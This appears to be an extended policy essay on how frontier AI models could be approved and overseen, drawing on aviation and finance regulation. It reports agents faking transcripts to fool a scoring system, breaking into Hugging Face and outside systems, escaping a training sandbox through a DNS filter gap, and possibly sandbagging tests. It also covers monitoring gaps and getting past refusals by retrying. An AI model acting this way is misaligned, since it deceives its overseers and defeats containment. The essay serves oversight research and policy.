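Both plans would deal with expertise better than the FAA does. Google wants the body to pay market salaries and employ people with security clearances. Industry funding is less of a problem than it sounds if the fees are compulsory and no company can reduce them after a bad result. Control of the board matters more. Google would mix independent directors with industry representatives, while Hassabis mentions independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Neither a model's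 developer nor that developer's rivals should vote on decisions about that model.

The MAX reviews make a weakness in Google's plan easy to see. A company could respond to an auditor's findings and plan its corrections before the report was final. The final report would go to the body in confidence, which is reasonable for a list of security flaws. But if it left out problems the company had already fixed, the body might never learn that the same kind of flaw kept coming back. The body should therefore receive the first draft too.

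The federal supervisor now looks like the most doubtful part of the FINRA model. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running by the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within days of his essay, news broke that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described the proposed body as an independent regulator that would vet models with the industry's input. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

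OpenAI, Anthropic and Google went ahead with work on a standards body anyway. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to launch it without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

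Such a body could still write useful tests and train the examiners a later regulator would need. But it would resemble Boeing's unit without FAA oversight. No public authority could correct a weak standard or withdraw the body's powers, and a developer could leave if it disliked a result.

Congress could add the supervisor later. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, another organization Google cites as a model, began in 1968 as a voluntary body that set standards for power companies. In 2005, two years after a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people, Congress made such standards compulsory under a federal agency's supervision.

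## Developer self-assessment and independent findings in AI so far

No frontier developer yet answers to a standards body with that kind of legal backing. The company that builds a model usually decides whether it is safe enough to release, and outsiders have only recently begun to check those decisions. The checks differ in what outsiders can see and in what happens if they disagree with the company.

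| Assessor | Current example | What the assessor can see | If the assessor objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Anthropic's risk reports | Weights, training data, internal reasoning and versions without safeguards, with no time limit | The developer decides what to do |
| An outsider who reads the developer's assessment | METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic | The internal version of the report | The outsider can criticise it in public |
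| An outsider working inside the company | METR's team at Anthropic | Nearly everything the company's own risk team can use | The same |
| A government tester | CAISI; Britain's AI Security Institute | The model, sometimes without its safeguards | The tester can warn the developer and other officials |
| An assessment body that the law requires | The EU's rules for some biometric systems | Documents and training data, and the model itself if necessary | The developer cannot sell the system |
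| A regulator | China's filing system | The provider's test results and the service | The service cannot open |

Only the last two can keep a product off the market, and neither examines frontier models for dangers such as loss of control.

### Why developers do most of the judging

A developer has far more information about its models than an outside reviewer could read. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to other organisations' real computer systems during hacking tests. It later searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first scan flagged 9.2 million. Spending a minute on each would take one person about 77 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The review found no new case as serious as those already known.

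But the same episode is good evidence for outside review. Anthropic's original search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set in which Claude could reach the internet. Staff noticed the set in August, when they looked again to collect transcripts for METR, an outside group, and it contained a fourth incident.

Using Claude to check Claude's behaviour could also miss problems, since the reviewer and the model under review may treat the same things as acceptable. An outside evaluator could repeat the search with another developer's open-weight model, run on Anthropic's computers so that the transcripts stayed there.

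Self-assessment is also faster. Anthropic published its latest risk report on August 14, and METR's review of its misalignment section came out on October 20, almost ten weeks later. A developer that releases a model every few months can't wait that long each time. But an evaluator who already works inside the company could start before the model is finished, so the delay is mostly a reason to bring evaluators in earlier.

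Protecting developers' secrets is a more serious problem. METR (2026) reported two attacks on its own systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes it lost nothing sensitive but treated both attacks as near misses. A government that required developers to send weights to several small nonprofits would give thieves several more places to steal them from.

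Outsiders can also make testing more dangerous. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In a separate incident, Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In every case the model was running without its cyber safeguards, as such tests require. Evaluators should run these versions on well-isolated computers.

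A developer has a lot to gain from a favourable assessment of its own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts a critic's complaint about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. The letter called the break-ins "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The letter's explanation was more favourable to Anthropic than the one in the company's own technical account of August 31, which blames poor security but also two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

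### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic began inviting outside reviews as a practice run. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, rated the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

By August 2026 the reports had grown to 186 pages. The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes three main kinds of claim:

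- The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
- They are unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if they did.

Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, whereas its previous report had said "very low", as a cybersecurity blogger pointed out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous content, had a gap that no one noticed for eleven months. Self-assessment can therefore produce unwelcome findings, though this one came late.

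Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR (2026) says it saw more for a March review of an earlier risk report, including a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to over two dozen questions.

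METR's best guess in October was that Anthropic had the risk level right. But METR relied mainly on the claim that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to their training or safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

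It matters which claim supports the conclusion. A model that can't do much damage is fairly safe even if its goals are bad and nobody is watching it, but that reassurance weakens with each more capable model. METR's agreement applied to July's models, and Anthropic released version 5.2 less than three weeks after the review.

The internal report also contained examples, which Anthropic had left out of the public one, that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples didn't change METR's view of the overall risk, but they weakened one of the three supports for that view. Anthropic's June framework says readers should be able to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk from public information. The August report seems to have met that standard for the overall risk, but not for the strength of the safeguards.

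Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. Even an unused veto is a problem, because the public can't know about reviews a developer blocked.

METR had previously accepted an Anthropic conclusion but not the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The claim drew on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed about the risk only because of other evidence, such as its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

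Anthropic was probably right but, in aviation terms, had not shown compliance. The FAA can withhold approval in that situation, but METR could only publish its criticism, and the models were already in use.

METR came closer to disputing a decision in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic writes these thresholds itself and, according to the August report, had recently updated the one for automated AI research. The company therefore sets the limit, revises it and decides whether a model has crossed it, while aviation divides these jobs between the manufacturer and the regulator.

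### More access, fewer published details

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the information and report their conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members with company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

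Anthropic can still remove confidential details. METR could freely state its main conclusions in its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But according to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR listed the omissions as far as it could without revealing the redacted information.

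Cotra (2026), who works at METR, had explained in September why this kind of redaction is harmful. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring loss-of-control risk, so evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. If they publish only a verdict, readers can hardly tell a careful investigation from a lazy one. Publishing the evidence would let other scientists check the reasoning and make it harder for developers to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

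Deep access and full publication therefore conflict. A private evaluator has no good way to resolve this, but a regulator would. The FAA sees a lot of Boeing's confidential data, and the public doesn't need to see all of it because the agency answers to Congress and the courts. A law could similarly require AI evaluators to send their complete findings to a government agency and publish a redacted version.

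### OpenAI, METR and the Hugging Face attack

METR had much narrower access when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and from the agents' messages to each other.

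The agents had tampered with some of this evidence. They believed that a scoring system would read their transcripts and researched ways to fake, edit or delete them. METR found that agents had successfully faked parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The faking it found was all small in scale, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts.

METR also couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. METR therefore couldn't repeat a test under different conditions, as investigators did with the 787's battery. Any approval law should require developers to preserve a model involved in a serious incident, along with the software around it, until investigators have finished.

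Henry adds that neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page one mentions interpretability. Interpretability methods may not have been ready for such a complicated case. Still, METR and OpenAI relied on the same kind of evidence, so a second investigation wasn't a fully independent check on the first.

On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Its investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of what the three had done.

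The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep advanced models possible to monitor. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. They also feared that the company's messages about the firings had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

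The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak could have been doing his job and still have broken a rule about how to do it. For evaluation, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than the dispute itself. An investigator with six days and 1,300 transcripts needs employees to explain what happened and point out what is missing, and they will say less if they think they could be fired for talking.

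A written agreement could list what staff may tell an evaluator and through which channel. The law should protect anyone who follows the agreement. Anthropic's framework would ban retaliation against people who report in good faith to the government or "other appropriate recipients". Naming evaluators explicitly would be safer.

### The EU's two routes

The EU's AI Act sets out a more formal choice between self-assessment and outside review for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, but not for general-purpose models.

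Under the first route, internal control, the developer checks its own quality management system and technical documents against the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product, without needing approval from anyone outside the company.

The second route goes through a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products. The body examines the developer's documents and quality system, and can see the training data. It can demand access to the trained model if it can't reach a conclusion in other ways. The developer can't sell the system without the body's certificate.

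Most systems will take the first route, internal control, because the Act prescribes it for seven of its eight areas of high-risk use, including hiring, education and credit. In the eighth, biometrics, a developer can choose internal control only if it has fully applied official European standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the approval rules for those products, which often require a notified body too. The Act's preamble gives certifiers' limited experience with these risks as one reason for relying on internal control, and describes this approach as suitable for an initial phase.

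The rule for biometrics makes sense because a detailed standard leaves the developer less to judge. But in the other seven areas, developers assess themselves whether or not such a standard exists. Frontier models have few settled standards, so by the logic of the biometrics rule they would need an outside assessor.

Outside certification can also fail. A French company, PIP, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. TÜV visited eight times in ten years, always with advance notice, and PIP hid the silicone. Someone evaluating an AI model who sees only the documents and tests the developer has prepared could be fooled just as easily.

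### Keeping evaluators independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where auditors would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited.

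METR's published reviews are decent evidence that it isn't simply a friendly evaluator. But METR has no authority to require access. Anthropic chose to grant it and could withdraw it, which might make any evaluator a little more cautious about a finding that would seriously hurt the company.

Anthropic acknowledges the risk of what it calls "evaluator shopping", in which developers pick whoever asks the least of them. Its framework suggests several remedies:

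- **Licensing.** The government would set qualifications, and evaluators would disclose their funding, shareholdings and other ties. This would exclude the worst candidates, but strict rules about social ties could exclude many of the best as well, because the field is so small.
- **Ratings.** An agency would grade evaluators on criteria such as the quality of their public reasoning. It would need to see the redacted evidence too, or it might mark down an evaluator for gaps that a developer had imposed.
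- **Random assignment.** Highly rated evaluators would be assigned to developers by lot, especially in high-stakes cases. This is the most direct answer to shopping, but it needs a pool of evaluators with similar skills. A draw between METR and a biosecurity group makes little sense if the question is whether a model could escape control.
- **Pooled funding.** Developers would pay into a common fund, or the government would pay, so no evaluator would depend on one client's money.

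Pooled funding wouldn't make an evaluator independent if it still depended on a developer for access. Evaluators need a legal right of access, which Anthropic's framework partly provides. Developers would have to give them their unredacted risk report, their most capable models and reasonable answers to questions. Evaluators could publish almost anything that wasn't confidential, so a veto like the one in October would presumably be illegal.

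The framework would also bar an evaluator from having a financial interest in the developer. Anthropic has engaged the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, alongside METR and SecureBio, and whether Accenture would qualify depends on how strictly people interpret this rule. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to bring Claude to corporate customers. Separate staff may do the evaluation, but the company still benefits if Claude sells well.

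### Which findings need an outsider most

Independence matters most where a finding requires a lot of judgement, the developer profits from one answer, and a mistake would be hard to reverse. Permission to publish a model's weights and a finding that a very capable model won't escape control both meet all three conditions. Independence also matters in deciding whether a developer has crossed its own warning threshold, because a "yes" may oblige it to slow down. An outsider should also investigate serious incidents, since the developer would otherwise be looking for its own mistakes.

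There probably aren't enough qualified evaluators even for this short list. METR has six people at Anthropic alone, and teams of that size at all six companies in the White House accord would take 36. Those evaluators need to understand frontier models, own no shares in the developers and turn down the salaries that developers pay. Biology and hacking risks require other specialists. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment across Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot covered only one danger, AI agents acting without authorisation inside the companies, over a single month.

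The best available evaluators could therefore assess a few of the most dangerous models each year, but not every release. Anthropic's framework would give developers six months after a law took effect to engage an evaluator. That may be enough time to sign a contract, but training new evaluators will take longer. Governments could start paying for that training before they pass any approval law.

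## Whether approval could be enforced

Even with enough trained evaluators, a regulator would still need a way to make developers wait for its decision. Aviation regulators seldom have this problem, because an airline flying an uncertified airliner would need airports, pilots and insurance, and anyone could look up the registration painted on the fuselage. An AI developer can run an unapproved model in its own data centre without outsiders noticing, and anyone who has the weights can copy them.

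### Models at work before release

Developers use new models themselves before the public gets them, so a rule that applies only at release takes effect after that use has begun. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the company gave staff limited access to a model it had trained for very long tasks, and suspended access after the model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed.

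OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve. It expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. Staff are now expected to pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

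The new arrangements partly failed on September 20, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. The agent was meant to use a stored, offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. The company's safety case had relied on the model having no route to the live internet and on monitors catching any successful attempt to reach it, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The monitors caught this attempt, but the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and someone had to stop the run by hand.

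OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. The company decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved.

No regulator ordered this pause, and a rule about release would not have applied to a model still in training. Supporters of approval would therefore require permission earlier, as Salvador's training authorisation does. The regulator would have no finished model to test then, so it would mainly approve the containment, the monitoring and the means of stopping a run. These are easier to check than a model's behaviour. An inspector could set off the alarm and time how long the run takes to stop, much as aviation regulators time an evacuation. An inspector who only read OpenAI's safety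 case would probably have missed the gap in the filter, but a drill might well have exposed the faulty shutdown.

The regulator would also need to learn about runs that nobody had declared. OpenAI disclosed the September escape within about a week. But TechSpot reported that an OpenAI agent had got past restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and that Australian authorities heard about it only in September. A frontier training run is hard to hide because of the chips it needs, but using a finished model takes far fewer chips and looks like ordinary work, so the regulator would depend on inspectors reading the logs and employees speaking up. *Certified Safe* recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers in the industry.

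### A 90-day review and a three-month lead

The US government can hold back a model that stays on an American developer's computers, but it can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. On December 3 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on a general index 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

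The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months according to Barry's comparison for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested slightly older models and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were about four months further behind on benchmarks with private data than on public ones.

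If every closed model had to wait 90 days for approval, Fable 5.1 would have reached the public on November 30 instead of September 1. Kimi, a Chinese model whose weights became public on November 4, would then have been ahead of every closed model on the market for 26 days. In fact, it came out 64 days after Fable 5.1. With a 30-day review, Fable 5.1 would still have had a lead of 34 days. In cybersecurity, a 90-day wait would cut closed models' lead from six or seven months to three or four.

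This is close to the worst case. A review only delays a launch, and the developer can keep improving its models during the wait. Some open-weight developers may also learn from closed models' answers. If so, delaying a closed model's release would slow them down too.

AISI values the six- or seven-month lead mainly because it gives defenders time to prepare before comparable hacking ability becomes available without safeguards. A 90-day review would take up about three of those months if only the regulator could use the model, but none if defenders such as hospitals and software companies also had access during the review.

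The regulator would still have to decide what to do about Kimi. It could forbid American companies to host or sell unapproved open-weight models, and banks would probably comply, but a criminal could download the weights anyway. A model's refusals would offer little protection. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI got past the refusal by retrying a few times.

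A ban would also take a tool away from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly does not yet cover open models.

Supporters of approval can reply that the most capable models in AISI's hacking tests have consistently been closed. A new danger is therefore likely to appear first at a company that US regulators have authority over, months before anyone can download a similar model. This delay is useful provided the government uses it to prepare for the release of such models.

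### Why a fixed threshold ages badly

A compute threshold determines which models need approval, but a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. The computing power used to train models has grown more than fourfold a year since 2017, according to *Certified Safe*, so more and more developers cross any fixed limit. At that rate, a developer using 1% as much as the leader would reach the leader's present level in about 3.3 years. The computing power needed for a given ability also halves about every eight months, so some models below the limit gain the abilities the limit was meant to catch.

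Moving the limit can't solve both problems. To keep covering only the largest training runs, the regulator would have to raise it fourfold each year. To keep covering the same abilities, it would have to lower it:

limit after *t* months = 10^26 × 2^(−*t*/8)

| Years after the law starts | Limit that covers only the largest runs | Limit that covers the same abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
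| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 4.4 × 10^24 |

After two years, the limits differ by a factor of 128.

The regulator could make better use of compute by setting a low limit, requiring every developer above it to run a short test of dangerous abilities, and fully reviewing only the models that do well. For example, one attempt at AISI's 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Ten attempts would cost less than $1,000 in computing, which even a small company could afford.

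A developer that wanted to avoid review might run the test badly on purpose, so the regulator would have to repeat some tests itself, including after release. It could do this without the developer's help if the weights are public.

### Checking that the approved model is the one in use

A hash can show that a file is the approved version of Heron, but not that Northfield's servers are running that file. Northfield might serve a cheaper or less cautious model to customers and keep the approved one for inspections.

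Volkswagen's emissions cheating is a precedent for using the power to withhold future approvals as a means of enforcement. After road tests revealed the excess pollution in 2014, the company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that did little. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, Volkswagen admitted the cheating only when it became clear that the agency and California would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

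An AI regulator could open an anonymous account, put the same questions to the public Heron and to its own approved copy, then compare the answers. Answers vary by chance, so it would need to compare many of them. Suppose Northfield uses a different model in a share *f* of conversations. The chance that *n* randomly timed conversations include at least one with the wrong model is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

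If the wrong model handles a fraction *f* = 1% of conversations, 300 conversations give about a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. Recognising it would take more conversations, because one odd answer is weak evidence. Northfield might also have an innocent explanation, such as switching to a compressed version at busy times, so the rules should require it to declare every version it serves.

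Inspectors using anonymous accounts can't detect a version that only staff or a few business customers use. Some recent AI chips can produce a signed record of the software running on them. If engineers extended these records reliably to the weights, inspectors could compare them with the approved hashes. For a public service, though, substitution should be easier to detect than it was with cars, because much of the testing of Heron could be automated, while the researchers who tested Volkswagens had to carry measuring equipment on the road.

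### Staff, money and pay

All these checks need staff, and CAISI has few. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it "tiny". CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says the centre's budget is $11 million and wants to raise it to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's 2026 funding nearer $15 million because of a loan, and estimates that even a limited version of the centre needs $26 million a year. Obernolte thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

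The FAA's certification service has more than 1,400 staff, who would cost more than $280 million a year at $200,000 each. At the same rate, $11 million would pay for 55 people and leave nothing for computers.

An AI regulator could manage with far fewer than 1,400 people. Suppose six developers each submit five models a year and each review takes 30 days. Three teams could handle the resulting 900 days of reviewing if applications arrived evenly. At 20 people per team, that would take 60 people, plus inspectors for internal use and substitution.

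Hiring the right 60 people would be harder. Most federal salaries stop a little below $200,000, while frontier developers have advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares. Congress could exempt the regulator from the usual pay limits and charge developers for reviews. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data. Thirty reviews at that price would raise $120 million, more than Obernolte thinks CAISI needs.

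Money would not make the agency stable, however. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the centre still had no permanent leader in November. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That arrangement would make the centre a poor choice to hold the power to refuse a release, given the critics' fears of political abuse.

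### Recognition between countries

Airlines could hardly operate if every country tested every aircraft from scratch. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept each other's airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft if they meet common minimum standards. For new designs, authorities agree that the one in the manufacturer's country will do the full examination. The importing country's authority then issues its own certificate after a shorter review, focused on new features and differences between the two countries' rules. The FAA, for example, doesn't have to repeat all of EASA's work on a new Airbus.

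Enforcing approval depends on trust between regulators, which the 737 MAX crashes damaged. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but EASA did its own review and waited until January 2021.

Recognising other countries' approvals would be useful for AI too. Otherwise, a developer might have to give its model's weights to regulators in several countries, where thieves could target each copy, and wait for each regulator to decide. But governments have almost no approvals to recognise yet. China's filings come closest, and they mostly concern the content a model may generate.

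Shared testing is a more realistic start. CAISI and AISI both tested GLM-5.2 for hacking ability and reached similar conclusions. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Two governments that agree on results like these could eventually accept each other's tests. They would have to exchange the evidence, though, and CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

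Recognition between the United States and China is much further away. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information on AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

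Neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to let the other's examiners inspect its best models, or to accept a safety finding it can't check. Exchanging incident reports requires much less trust, and aviation authorities do it routinely. If OpenAI's agents escape through a service that supplies software packages, a Chinese regulator could use the incident report to check its own developers' systems without seeing the weights of any American model.
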